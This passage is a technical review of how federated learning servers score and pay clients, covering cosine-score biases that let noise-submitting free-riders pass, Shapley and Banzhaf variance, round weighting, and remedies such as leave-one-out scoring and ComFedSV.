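In Fraboni and colleagues' model of training, honest updates get smaller as the global model fits clients' data better. If clients' data differ, individual updates never disappear, but they start to cancel out. Suppose a parameter is at 0, and its best value is +1 for one client's data and −1 for another's. If each client moves the parameter 39 per cent of the way to its own best value, they send updates of +0.39 and −0.39, which average to zero.

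Researchers have observed both effects. *The Future of Large Language Model Pre-training is Federated* (2024) reports that the average client update starts out much larger than the gradients clients apply at each local step, then shrinks to a similar or much smaller size as the clients' models converge. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) found that under FedAvg, different clients' updates were almost at right angles to one another. The average of $K$ such updates of equal length is only $1/\sqrt{K}$ times as long as each one.

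Gradients do not always shrink as training proceeds, however. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) shows a language model whose gradient more than doubled in length late in a long run, and traces this to an interaction between the learning-rate schedule and two standard training techniques. The learning rate is usually falling by then, so longer gradients may not produce longer updates, but a server would do better to measure the trend than to assume it.

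Disagreement between clients affects a cosine score more than shrinkage does, because the cosine ignores length. If ten honest updates of equal length were halved but kept their directions, no score would change. If they instead became perpendicular to one another, each would score $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, against the average, and only because the average contains a tenth of that update. With a pass mark of 0.50, all ten clients would fail even though none was a free-rider.

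### The self-inclusion bias

A client that sends random numbers also gets credit for its own share of the average. Write $\delta_i$ for client $i$'s update and $\bar\delta$ for the equally weighted average of $K$ updates. Then

$$\delta_i \cdot \bar\delta = \frac{\|\delta_i\|^2}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i \cdot \delta_j$$

Because noise is almost at right angles to every other update, the sum on the right is close to zero. Dividing by the two lengths gives the score that Sendros and colleagues derive for a noise update:

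$$\cos(\delta_i, \bar\delta) \approx \frac{\|\delta_i\|}{K\,\|\bar\delta\|}$$

If there are ten clients, a noise update has length 2.11 and the average update has length 0.33, the noise update scores 2.11/(10 × 0.33), or 0.64. This is above a pass mark of 0.50, even though the noise is unrelated to the task.

Sendros and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits, and its predictions were within 4 per cent of the measured score each time. The noise updates had a length of about 2.1 throughout, so their scores rose as the average shrank.

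| Round | Length of average update | Score of noise update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.117 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.303 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.496 |
| 12 | 0.42 | 0.513 |
| 18 | 0.31 | 0.681 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.640 |

They date the crossing of the 0.50 mark to round 10, but their measurements first show a pass in round 12.

Sendros and colleagues attribute the fall in honest clients' scores to their shrinking updates, but this can explain only part of the fall. In round 20 the noise accounts for 0.21 of the average's length, which leaves about 0.25 for the other nine clients, since the two parts are at right angles. If those nine clients were honest and their updates all pointed the same way, each would still score 0.77. If their updates were all at right angles to one another, each update would have a length of about 0.85 and score 0.26. Honest scores averaged 0.28 in the last five rounds, so the honest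 clients' updates had probably stopped pointing the same way.

The free-rider also chooses how much noise to send, and noise about five times as long would have passed in round 2. The fraud is easy to commit by accident late in training, but a free-rider that understood the formula could commit it earlier by sending longer noise.

Xu and colleagues rescale all updates to the same length before scoring, which removes this option. In round 20, rescaling would also have stopped the noise from outscoring honest clients. But if the honest updates were at right angles to one another, every client would score 0.32, and the server could not tell noise from honest updates.

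### Proportional pay and a pass-or-fail gate

The experiment had 30 clients with uneven mixes of digits, and the server chose ten in each of 20 rounds. Five clients were adversaries. Two sent updates of zero, two sent random noise, and one resent an update from five rounds earlier. Sendros and colleagues compared proportional pay with their pass-or-fail rule, which had a pass mark of 50 out of 100. They ran the experiment three times with different random seeds.

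In the run described in most detail, seven to nine honest clients passed the gate in each of the first five rounds, and no adversary did. Honest clients began to fail in rounds 6 to 9, and in rounds 10 to 13 at most two clients passed. Nobody passed in round 14, so the contract paid nothing. In rounds 17 to 20 only adversaries passed, so clients submitting noise received the whole reward.

Between the first five rounds and the last five, the mean honest score fell from 72.1 to 28.0, while the mean noise score rose from 6.1 to 48.8. Both noise means look too low. The individual measurements from rounds 17 to 20 average 61, and counting round 16, which has no noise measurement, as zero gives 48.8.

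The table below separates the effect of the score from that of the gate, using a round with nine identical honest clients and one that sends noise. The early row uses an honest score of 72 and the noise score from round 2, and the late row uses an honest score of 28 and the noise score from round 20.

| Stage | Honest score | Noise score | Noise's share, proportional pay | Noise's share, gate at 50 |
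|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 72 | 12 | 2% | 0% |
| Late | 28 | 64 | 20% | 100% |

Late in training, paying by cosine score alone gives noise twice its share by headcount. Adding the gate gives noise all of the payment and leaves nine honest clients with nothing. Early in training, the gate does slightly better than proportional pay. Hiding the scores cryptographically doesn't affect these results, because the same clients would have been paid under a public pass mark.

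Over all three runs, adversaries collected 24.5 per cent of the tokens under the gate and 10.3 per cent under proportional pay. An equal split among clients would have given them 16.7 per cent. Their share under the gate ranged from 15 to 32 per cent between runs. On average, they took all the tokens in three rounds per run under the gate. If every paid round distributed the same amount, those rounds account for about 16 of the 24.5 percentage points.

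Under proportional pay, three of the five adversaries collected the entire 10.3 per cent, because the other two sent zeros, which always score zero. Those three made up 10 per cent of the clients, so over a whole run they earned about as much as they would have under equal pay.

Sendros and colleagues also prove that adversaries get a larger share under a gate than under proportional pay when everyone passes and honest clients have the higher scores. Suppose 20 honest clients score 75 each and one adversary registers ten identities that score 50 each. The adversary gets 25 per cent under proportional pay and 33 per cent under the gate, which pays everyone who passes equally, regardless of score. The theorem does not cover the late monopoly, in which the honest clients fail and the noise has the higher score.

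Rewards were also more unequal among honest clients under the gate. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all clients receive the same amount and approaches 1 if one receives everything, rose from 0.22 under proportional pay to 0.46. Sendros and colleagues do not report which honest clients lost out, but those with unusual mixes of digits are the most likely, since they would have been the first to fall below the pass mark.

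A client could also pass the gate in the published design simply by proving that some number other than its score exceeds 50, because the cryptographic proof does not bind the client to the score the server gave it. Sendros and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having the server sign each score. Their simulation used a stand-in for the part that checks proofs, so it did not test this attack.

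### Leaving the client out of the average

Sendros and colleagues propose several remedies but did not test them. The most direct is to compare each client with the average of the others. *Fair Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Client Contribution Estimation* gives the formula, in which $p_i$ is the client's weight in the average:

$$\bar\delta_{-i} = \frac{\bar\delta - p_i\,\delta_i}{1-p_i}$$

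A noise update would now score close to zero at every stage. Sendros and colleagues worry that scoring updates this way would need more complex cryptographic proofs. But in the system they built, the server computes the scores from updates it can see, and the proof covers only the comparison with the pass mark. The server could therefore change how it calculates scores without changing the proof.

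The remedy would hurt clients with rare data. In the three-client example, M's score would fall from 0.45 to zero, the same as noise, while A and B would each score 0.71. Honest clients whose updates have drifted to right angles late in training would also score zero. The server would stop paying for noise, but with a pass mark of 0.50 it would not pay these honest clients either.

Two free-riders can also restore the bias by sending the same noise. If two of the ten clients in round 20 had done this and the other eight had sent unrelated updates of length 0.85, each copy would have scored 0.66 against the average of the other nine updates.

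### Moving thresholds and score histories

The pass mark can be lowered when honest clients' scores fall generally, but this cannot separate them from free riders when noise scores higher than honest updates. In rounds 17 to 20, any mark low enough to admit the typical honest client would also have admitted the noise.

The direction in which the mark should move depends on the score. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, raise theirs as the model converges:

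$$\Theta^t = \Theta_{\text{base}} + \gamma\,\text{conv}(w^t) - \delta\,\text{anomaly rate}^t$$

Here $\text{conv}(w^t)$ grows as training becomes more stable, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are settings. The same rule applied to Sendros and colleagues' scores would have excluded honest clients even sooner. It suits FLARE better because part of a client's reputation comes from comparing its update with a moving average of its own earlier ones. Younesi and colleagues found that 95 per cent of honest updates had a cosine above 0.85 on their measure after convergence. A client with rare data can do well on such a test because its updates can be consistent without resembling anyone else's. A free-rider that sends the same noise every time can also do well, so FLARE checks for outliers too. The last term lowers the threshold when many updates look suspicious, which protects honest clients when there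 are many false positives but also makes the threshold more lenient during a real attack.

In FLARE, a client whose reputation falls below the threshold still contributes to the model, but with its weight reduced in proportion to its reputation. The server excludes the client only if its reputation falls below half the threshold. If a payment rule worked the same way with a threshold of 50, an honest client scoring 28 would receive 56 per cent of a full payment, whereas a strict cutoff would give it nothing.

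Score histories help because noise starts with low scores. The 11 noise scores that Sendros and colleagues list average 0.46, so a server that averaged over the whole run would still have narrowly rejected the noise in round 20. The last four average 0.61, so a server that used only those would have accepted it. A longer history therefore gives better protection here, but it also lets Nakamura's dynamic free-riders keep benefiting from their early work. Clients that join late have no history, so a free-rider among them has no low scores to hold it back and an honest client has no high scores to help it.

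FLARE lowers a client's reputation faster than it raises it. If a good round adds 0.02 and a bad one subtracts 0.10, a client needs five good rounds to make up for each bad one. Part of the reputation also depends on how often the client takes part and how steady its response times are. Younesi and colleagues mean this to catch free-riders that rarely participate, but an honest hospital with an unreliable connection would also score lower.

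Ranking clients within each round avoids the need for a pass mark that stays valid throughout training. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a scheme that paid real tokens to anonymous participants for training a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. Gauntlet scores each update by how much it reduces the model's error on sample data. Lidin and colleagues found that a participant's score could change greatly from one round to the next even if its behaviour had not, but that the rankings within a round were informative. The server therefore ranks a few randomly chosen participants in each round and uses the results to update their ratings in OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. In a simulation, a participant that trained on twice as much data soon earned a higher rating, and one that had fallen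 three rounds behind dropped in the ratings.

Gauntlet subtracts the lowest final score from every participant's score, squares the results and divides the reward in proportion. Three participants with scores of 1, 2 and 4 would get 0, 10 and 90 per cent of the reward. The lowest scorer always gets nothing, however good the whole group is. Late in training, the rule could turn small differences between honest participants into large differences in pay.

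*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used Gauntlet to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. It scaled updates relative to the median length so that no participant could dominate the average. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre. This is good evidence that rankings and running ratings can support a long training run with unvetted participants. It is weak evidence about rare data, because Gauntlet assigns participants text from a common pool and checks that they used it, which is not possible with a hospital's private records.

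### Stopping early

A server could also end training before the average update becomes short enough for noise to pass the gate. In the run described above, it would have had to stop by about round 11, when the gate was already rejecting most honest clients.

The accuracy lost by stopping training early varies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When to Stop Federated Learning*, used synthetic test images to decide when to stop training a chest X-ray classifier, which saved up to 74 per cent of the rounds and kept accuracy within 1 per cent of the best. But *Beyond Fixed Rounds* (2026) found that on three other kinds of medical image, training for an average of 12 to 45 rounds past the stopping point chosen using a validation set improved performance by 3.9 to 12.3 per cent.

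Stopping training early may also cost rare-data clients more than others. The Shapley score of Huang and colleagues' Maverick, a rare-data client, rose during training, so a server that stopped at round 50 would have paid it only for the rounds in which its scores were lowest.

### Paying more for early rounds

The opposite timing problem arises if early work is worth more than late work and the server pays the same for both. Yan, Wang and Li (2021), in *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 64 clients. Each client used only part of its data for a set number of rounds, then switched to all of it. If the switch came as late as about round 20, the final model was markedly less accurate than one trained on all the data from the start, and further training did not close the gap. The effect persisted when Yan and colleagues changed the learning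 rate, the batch size and other settings.

Some researchers call the early rounds of training a critical learning period. Their experiment held back data at every client at once, so it shows that a federation needs enough data early on, but not whether one client's update is worth more in round 5 than in round 50. Designing a payment rule would require that comparison.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Carpe Diem*, designed a contract scheme around this finding, called R3T (Right Reward Right Time). The server publishes a menu of contracts, each specifying an amount of effort, a round in which to join, and a reward. Clients differ in capability, which the server cannot observe, and the menu is meant to make each client best off with the contract designed for its type. The reward for a client of type $k$ is

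$$R_k = r_k + \theta_k\,h(t_k)\,e_k$$

where $r_k$ is a base salary, $\theta_k$ the client's capability, $e_k$ its effort and $t_k$ the round in which it joins. During the critical period, $h(t) = 1 + \vartheta/\ln(2t)$, where $\vartheta$ sets the size of the early bonus. Afterwards $h(t) = 1$. The server treats a round as critical if a measure based on clients' gradients has risen by at least a set percentage since the previous round.

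In the model, each additional unit of effort costs a client more than the last, and the client's best level of effort is proportional to $h(t)$. The bonus therefore grows with the square of $h(t)$. If $\vartheta$ is 1 and the critical period lasts ten rounds, a client that joins in round 1 does 2.4 times as much work as it would in round 11 and earns six times the bonus. In round 10, it would earn 1.8 times the round 11 bonus.

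In simulation, the server's net benefit after paying clients was 7.2 per cent higher with R3T than with a similar contract that ignored time. Some of this gain comes from the simulation's design, which values effort using the same function $h(t)$ that sets the bonus. Nguyen and colleagues also trained real models with ten simulated clients. R3T tended to reach its target accuracy in about 20 rounds, compared with about 61 for a conventional scheme, and its final accuracy was up to 9 per cent higher. In this experiment, the clients with the largest and most varied datasets joined early because they were assumed to respond to the contracts as the theory predicts. The result shows the benefit of having such clients at the start, but the experiment did not test whether a bonus would attract them.

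In R3T, the server judges a client's effort from records such as the amount of data the client contributed, the rounds it took part in, and a digital fingerprint of its model. R3T does not measure the quality of the client's work. The fingerprint can show that nobody has altered the model file, but not that the file came from training. A free-rider could therefore sign the contract with the largest early bonus and send noise. Nguyen and colleagues leave free-riding to future work. They also define high-quality contributions partly as large amounts of data whose distribution is close to that of the learning task, which would exclude a small hospital with data on one rare disease.

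A server could instead multiply each round's contribution score by a bonus that is larger in early rounds. This would help against clients that submit noise, because noise gets its lowest cosine scores at the start. But it would also enlarge early errors, such as the negative score M received in the first round because of dilution when the server recombined updates.

Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, argue for paying early joiners more for a reason that does not depend on critical periods: whoever joins first takes a greater risk that the project will fail, and encourages others to follow. They study parties that pool their data, and point out that the ordinary Shapley value ignores when each party joined. Dividing that value by the joining time can leave a latecomer worse off than if it had stayed out. Suppose two parties are worth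 0.2 each alone and 1 together, so that each has a Shapley value of 0.5. If the second to join has its value divided by five, it gets 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 it is worth alone.

The scheme's rules give nothing to a party whose data never helps, however early it joins. The paper also notes that a hospital may join late because it needs time to standardise records or obtain patients' consent. To protect specialists, the rules require equal rewards for any two parties if the model is worthless when either is missing. This rule doesn't protect M in the three-client example. A and B can replace each other, so neither is as indispensable as M, and M has no claim to a matching reward. The scheme may therefore pay M less for arriving late.

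## Why the same client can receive different scores

If a server trained the same model twice on the same clients' data, it would probably pay them differently each time. The second run might start from a different random seed, select different clients in each round, combine their updates with a different rule, or count different rounds towards the total.

Statisticians split the error of an estimate into two parts. If $\hat\phi$ is a client's score in one run and $\phi$ is its true contribution by some yardstick, then

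$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi - \phi)^2\bigr] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi] - \phi\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi)$$

The first term is the square of the bias, which is how far the score would be off on average over many runs. The second is the variance, which is how widely single runs scatter around that average. Averaging the scores from repeated runs reduces the variance but not the bias. The dilution that gave client M a first-round score of about −0.10 is a bias, because it would recur in every run. When a client earns little because the server happened not to draw it in the most valuable rounds, the low score is due to variance.

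### The aggregation rule

Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, measured how much clients' scores depend on the aggregation rule. They ran more than 20,000 federations with eight rules: FedAvg, FedAvg with momentum, three rules that adapt the server's step size (FedAdagrad, FedAdam and FedYogi), the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. The federations trained image classifiers, with three clients on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and five on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST. In each round, the server computed Shapley values by recombining clients' updates. It then added up each client's values across rounds and converted the totals into percentages of the reward.

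Clients held different amounts of data but similar mixes of categories, so the researchers used each client's share of the data as its true contribution. They drew these shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to divide a whole at random. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the shares are. With $\alpha = 1$ every possible division is equally likely, and with $\alpha = 100$ the shares are nearly equal.

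They then asked whether the scores did better than simply paying everyone the same. With $n$ clients, equal pay differs from pay by dataset size by an expected squared distance of

$$d = \frac{n-1}{n^2\alpha + n}$$

The formula holds because each client's share averages $1/n$, which is also its share under equal pay. The expected squared distance is therefore the sum of the variances of the $n$ shares. For three clients and $\alpha = 1$, it is 2/12, or 0.167. A scoring method with a larger squared distance from the yardstick is worse than paying every client equally without scoring.

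The table gives some of the results when each client trained on its data twice per round. The squared distances are multiplied by 100, and the last column shows the average error, in percentage points of the total reward, for whichever client's reward was furthest from what it was due.

| Dataset and division | Equal pay (expected) | FedAvg | Krum | Worst client's error, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
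| CIFAR-10, very uneven ($\alpha=1$) | 16.67 | 3.71 | 22.71 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10, slightly uneven ($\alpha=10$) | 2.15 | 0.86 | 7.14 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, nearly even ($\alpha=100$) | 0.22 | 0.77 | 2.30 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100, very uneven | 16.67 | 0.62 | 41.23 | 5.3 |
| Handwritten digits, very uneven | 13.33 | 3.42 | 5.93 | 12.6 |
| Handwritten digits, nearly even | 0.16 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 7.5 |

Scoring clients was clearly better than paying them equally when their datasets differed greatly in size. When the sizes were nearly equal, all eight scoring rules did worse than equal pay, which is almost correct by construction in that case. The middle case was less clear than the CIFAR-10 row suggests, because only one of the eight rules beat equal pay at $\alpha = 10$ on handwritten digits with ten passes per round. No rule was consistently the most accurate, but Krum was clearly the worst.

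A small average distance can hide a large error for one client. Suppose three hospitals hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the data and a score gives them 47, 37 and 16 per cent of the reward. On the table's scale the distance is 2.5, against 12.7 for equal shares, so the score looks about five times better. But the largest hospital gets over a fifth less than it was due, and the smallest gets 60 per cent more. In the very uneven divisions, even the best rule's worst-client error was about 10 points or more on three of the four datasets. Geimer and colleagues give 10 per cent as the general figure, overlooking CIFAR-100, where the error was only 5 or 6 points.

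They also compared the rules with one another, without a reference standard. In the three-client federations, two rules could give the same client rewards that differed by up to half of the total. FedAvg agreed with the other rules more often than most did, but some of its gaps still reached 30 per cent. The gaps were about as wide for nearly even divisions as for very uneven ones. This was a fairly easy case because all clients had similar categories, so none had rare data that might lead a robust rule to discard its update.

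Geimer and colleagues argue that scores should not change if the data, the model and the training objective stay the same. That is reasonable for rules that produce similar models, such as FedAvg with and without momentum, but harder to accept for Krum. In the earlier example with four common-class clients, Krum discarded M's whole update, so M contributed nothing to the resulting model. A score of zero would correctly measure that contribution but misstate the value of M's data. A federation has to decide whether it is paying for clients' contributions to the model or for the value of their data before it can call the gap between two rules' scores an error.

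The choice of rule can also count as either variance or bias. It is a source of variance if we imagine the server picking a rule at random. But a federation that has settled on Krum will get Krum's scores in every run, so for its clients the effect is a bias.

### Scores when label quality falls in steps

Dataset size is a poor test of whether a score reflects quality. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) used a more direct test in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*. They gave five clients similar sets of CIFAR-10 photographs, then replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the clients' respective labels with random ones. A score that measures quality should fall steadily from the first client to the last, whose labels carry no information about the photographs.

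They tested two scores. The first is a cosine score smoothed over rounds. The second is GTG-Shapley (guided truncated gradient Shapley), a leading approximation to the Shapley value that recombines updates in each round. To reduce computation, it skips rounds in which the model barely improved, samples only some of the orders in which clients could join while making sure that every client appears equally often near the front, and stops evaluating an order once additional clients add little.

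The last shortcut can lower the score of a client with rare data. As Pejo and colleagues describe it, the server follows an order only while each newcomer adds more than a set threshold. In the three-client example, the server would stop before testing M in the orders A, B, M and B, A, M, because the second client adds nothing. M would then score 0.067 instead of 0.10 on the mostly common test set. A server that compared the group so far with the whole federation would avoid this, because it would detect the remaining ten-point gap in accuracy.

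The table shows each client's average share of the total score over ten runs. FedNova is the rule that corrects for unequal local steps.

| Rule and score | No random labels | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, cosine | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| Krum, cosine | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.192 | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| FedAvg, GTG-Shapley | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
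| FedNova, GTG-Shapley | 0.215 | 0.214 | 0.190 | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| Krum, GTG-Shapley | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.203 |

With FedAvg, the cosine score ranks the clients correctly and hardly varies between runs. But if the server paid in proportion to these scores, the client with clean labels would earn only 24 per cent more than the one whose labels were all random. To make pay reflect quality, the server would have to increase the differences between scores.

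Under Krum, the same score gives the clean client 0.188 and the fully noisy one 0.212. This reversal is larger than the variation between runs, so it is mostly bias, and averaging more runs would not remove it. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum performs poorly when nearly every client is faulty to some degree. Its selection rule may explain the reversal. Krum uses a single client's update as the global update, so a cosine score measures resemblance to whichever client Krum picked. The researchers used five clients and set Krum to allow for two bad ones, which means it rates each update by its distance to just one neighbour. Krum can therefore pick from any two updates that happen to lie close together, and the scores suggest that it often picked noisier clients.

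GTG-Shapley did not rank the clients by label noise under any aggregation rule, although with FedNova it came close for the first four clients. Under FedAvg, the client with 75 per cent random labels had the highest average score. Scores also varied from run to run by 0.025 to 0.057, about as much as the clients' averages differed, so a single run could easily rank the useless client above the clean one.

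A further experiment makes it difficult to say what GTG-Shapley was measuring. Pejo and colleagues divided the photographs very unevenly, so that one client held 51 per cent of them and another 10 per cent. The cosine score under FedAvg gave these two clients 56 and 9 per cent of the total score, while GTG-Shapley gave them 19 and 22 per cent. The researchers conclude that the cosine score follows quantity and GTG-Shapley follows quality, but GTG-Shapley did not follow quality in the noise experiment. They had shifted and rescaled the GTG-Shapley values so that none was negative and the total was 1, which may have hidden larger differences in the original values. The result is evidence against GTG-Shapley as they used it more than against Shapley values in general, which have detected noisy clients in other experiments.

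Participants can also manipulate contribution scores deliberately.

### The random seed

Even with a fixed rule and every client present, training involves chance. The random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices, determines the model's initial parameters and the order in which clients process their examples. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) measured the effect by valuing 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the seed. The rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.001 for leave-one-out scores and 0.038 for Shapley values, where 0 means no relation. The values of the mislabelled images overlapped heavily with those of the correctly labelled ones.

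The experiment scored single images, and one image among many changes a model so little that chance can easily hide its effect. A client's whole dataset has a much larger effect, so its score should be steadier. Scores could still be unstable in federations where each client holds very little data, or where many clients hold much the same data.

The obvious remedy is to define a group's value as the average performance of its model over many training runs. This multiplies the cost of a method that is already expensive. Wang and Jia propose changing the score instead, to one that John Banzhaf devised in the 1960s to measure voting power:

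$$b_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The Banzhaf value gives every group of clients the same weight, while the Shapley value divides the total weight equally among group sizes. With ten clients, a client can join only one group of nine, and the Shapley value gives that group a tenth of the total weight. Each of the 126 groups of four gets less than a thousandth. A chance error in testing the largest or smallest group therefore changes the Shapley value much more than the same error in testing a mid-sized group. If each group's measured accuracy has an independent random error of about one percentage point, the error in a client's score is about 1.4 points for leave-one-out, 0.22 for the Shapley value and 0.06 for the Banzhaf value.

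Wang and Jia generalize the comparison with what they call the safety margin, the largest disturbance to the measured performances that cannot reverse the order of any two clearly distinguishable participants. The Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all scores that satisfy the Shapley axioms other than efficiency.

A federation that adopts the Banzhaf value for its steadier scores can also greatly reduce the rewards of clients whose data is redundant. In a federation with nine clients like A and one like M, where rare cases make up a tenth of the test set, the Shapley value gives every client 0.10. The Banzhaf value also gives M 0.10, but it gives each common-class client only 0.0035, because such a client improves only groups that contain none of the other eight. The Banzhaf values don't add up to the model's accuracy, so the server has to rescale them before dividing a budget.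 M would then receive 76 per cent of the reward instead of 10 per cent.

### Rounds that a client misses

Most per-round scores give zero to clients the server did not select for that round. This convention goes back to *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the federated Shapley value, the sum of a client's per-round Shapley values.

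Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, showed that two clients with the same data can receive very different scores when clients are selected at random. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with ten clients, drawing three at random in each of ten rounds, and gave one client an exact copy of another's data. Across 50 repetitions, the two clients' total scores differed by more than half of the larger total 65 per cent of the time, although the Shapley value's symmetry axiom requires them to be equal.

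The chance that the server draws the first twin and not the second in a given round is

$$p = \frac{m(N-m)}{N(N-1)}$$

where $N$ is the number of clients and $m$ the number drawn. Here that is 0.23, and the reverse is equally likely, so in nearly half of the rounds exactly one twin takes part. Over ten rounds, they attend the same number of rounds only about 18 per cent of the time.

Unequal attendance explains only part of the gap. If every attended round added the same amount to a client's score, a difference of more than half would arise in about 30 per cent of repetitions. Much of the rest probably comes from which rounds each twin attended. For example, if the model's improvement halves with every round and the three selected clients share it equally, a client drawn in rounds 2, 5 and 8 scores exactly half as much as its twin drawn in rounds 1, 4 and 7. A longer run would even out the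 number of rounds each client attends, but would not help much if the first few rounds still accounted for most of the improvement.

Wang and colleagues noticed that early rounds produce inflated scores. They divided each round's scores by their overall size before adding them up, so that late rounds count as much as early ones. This made clients with noisy labels much easier to identify, but the scores no longer add up to the model's total improvement. They also found that when data was non-IID, clients selected only a few times were more likely to end with a negative total.

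The federated Shapley value's sensitivity to order has been presented as a strength, because data that arrives late may improve the model less. That defence works better where clients choose when to join. When the server selects clients at random, two clients who offer identical data on the same terms can be paid differently because of the draw. Fan and colleagues point out that their scores are equal on average over all possible draws, but a federation usually trains its model only once, so the differences may not average out.

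To fix this, Fan and colleagues estimate what the absent clients would have contributed. Their utility matrix has one row for each round and one column for each possible group of clients. Each entry is the improvement that the group's combined update would have brought in that round. With ten clients there are 1,024 groups, counting the empty one, but a server that has received three updates can test only eight of them, less than 1 per cent of the row.

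The missing entries should be predictable because the table has a lot of repetition in it. A group's usefulness changes gradually from one round to the next, and groups of similar clients have similar effects. Streaming services rely on the same kind of regularity when they predict a viewer's rating of a film from other people's ratings. The server describes each round $t$ by a short list of numbers $w_t$ and each group $S$ by another, $h_S$, and looks for lists whose products match the entries it has observed:

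$$\min_{W,H} \sum_{t} \sum_{S \subseteq I_t} \bigl(\mathcal{U}_{t,S} - w_t^{\top} h_S\bigr)^2 + \lambda\bigl(\|W\|_F^2 + \|H\|_F^2\bigr)$$

Here $I_t$ is the set of clients drawn in round $t$, $\mathcal{U}_{t,S}$ is an observed improvement, $W$ and $H$ collect all the lists, and the last term discourages extreme values. The products fill in the rest of the table, and the server computes ordinary Shapley values from the completed table to get the completed federated Shapley value, or ComFedSV.

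If the errors in any one column of the completed table add up to at most $\delta$, each score is off by at most $2\delta/N$. Twins' scores can err in opposite directions, so they can differ by at most $4\delta/N$. If the table is completed perfectly, the twins are paid alike. Fan and colleagues prove that a few numbers per list are enough when the loss function is smooth and has a simple bowl shape. Neural networks do not meet this condition, but the tables Fan and colleagues computed for two networks had nearly as much repetition.

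In tests on three image datasets and one synthetic one, ComFedSV usually gave the twins closer scores than the federated Shapley value did. It was also better at ranking ten clients by the share of their data with added noise, which ranged from none to 45 per cent. Its ranking almost matched the one from a table with no missing entries. GTG-Shapley, by contrast, failed to follow label noise, though the tasks and the type of noise were different.

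The method needs at least one round in which every client takes part, because the server cannot predict anything about a client that has never sent it an update. With ten clients and three per round, that round uses about as much communication as four ordinary rounds. Scoring also takes longer, by a factor of roughly the total number of clients divided by the number drawn, so a server that draws 30 per cent of its clients has to test about three times as many combinations.

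ComFedSV removes an unfairness between clients but doesn't change what each round's score measures. If recombining updates gives M a negative score whenever the server selects it, the completed table will contain similar negative values for the rounds M missed. Predictions for M may also be less reliable than those for other clients, because no other client has data like M's to help fill the gaps.

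Fan and colleagues assume that every client is willing to take part in every round and misses one only when the server does not select it. A hospital whose connection fails also leaves gaps in the table, and filling them in would mean paying the hospital for rounds in which it sent nothing. Some federations may want to do that, but a free-rider could then get paid by claiming to have been offline. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) describes random participation as another source of randomness in data valuation and leaves it to future work.

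### Rounds that the server counts

After training, the server still has to decide how much each round counts. Suppose an ordinary client scores 8, 4, 2 and 1 over four rounds, and a client with rare data scores 1, 2, 3 and 3. The scores of Huang and colleagues' Maverick rose similarly during training.

| Rounds counted | Ordinary client's share | Rare-data client's share |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 62% | 38% |
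| All, with weights falling from 1 to ¼ | 72% | 28% |
| All but the first | 47% | 53% |
| Only the last | 25% | 75% |

The rare-data client's share ranges from about a quarter to three quarters although its scores are the same in every row.

Published methods also differ on which rounds to count. Pejo leaves out the first round because the improvement of an untrained model would outweigh all later improvements. GTG-Shapley drops rounds with little overall improvement, which are mostly late ones. CELM, the class-by-class method from *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, counts only the earliest rounds and uses a moving average to damp fluctuations between them. In contrast, *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* reports results that favor later rounds. It tested scoring clients five rounds earlier or later than usual,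 and nearly all methods agreed better with the Shapley value in the later rounds. The paper explains that contributions are easier to assess once the model has converged.

In the volatility study, Geimer and colleagues used falling weights:

$$\phi_k(R) = \sum_{t=0}^{R} \frac{R-t}{R}\, \phi_k^t$$

Here $\phi_k^t$ is client $k$'s Shapley value in round $t$, and $R$ is the halting round, after which no rounds count. For each run, the study selected the value of $R$ that brought the scores closest to the yardstick. These values were spread throughout training, with some clustering at the beginning or the end. The study then used their average for each aggregation rule. A real server could not choose $R$ this way without already knowing what each client deserved, so a working federation would probably see larger errors than the study did.

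The choice of rounds matters more when clients' scores change during training. Pejo measured this change over nine rounds on census records, film reviews and CIFAR-10 images, with 4 or 20 clients. Scores were stable on the census records and wherever clients had similar data. They were least stable for four CIFAR-10 clients with differing (non-IID) data, where the standard deviation between rounds was about 3.7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with about 0.25 points for 20 clients with similar data.

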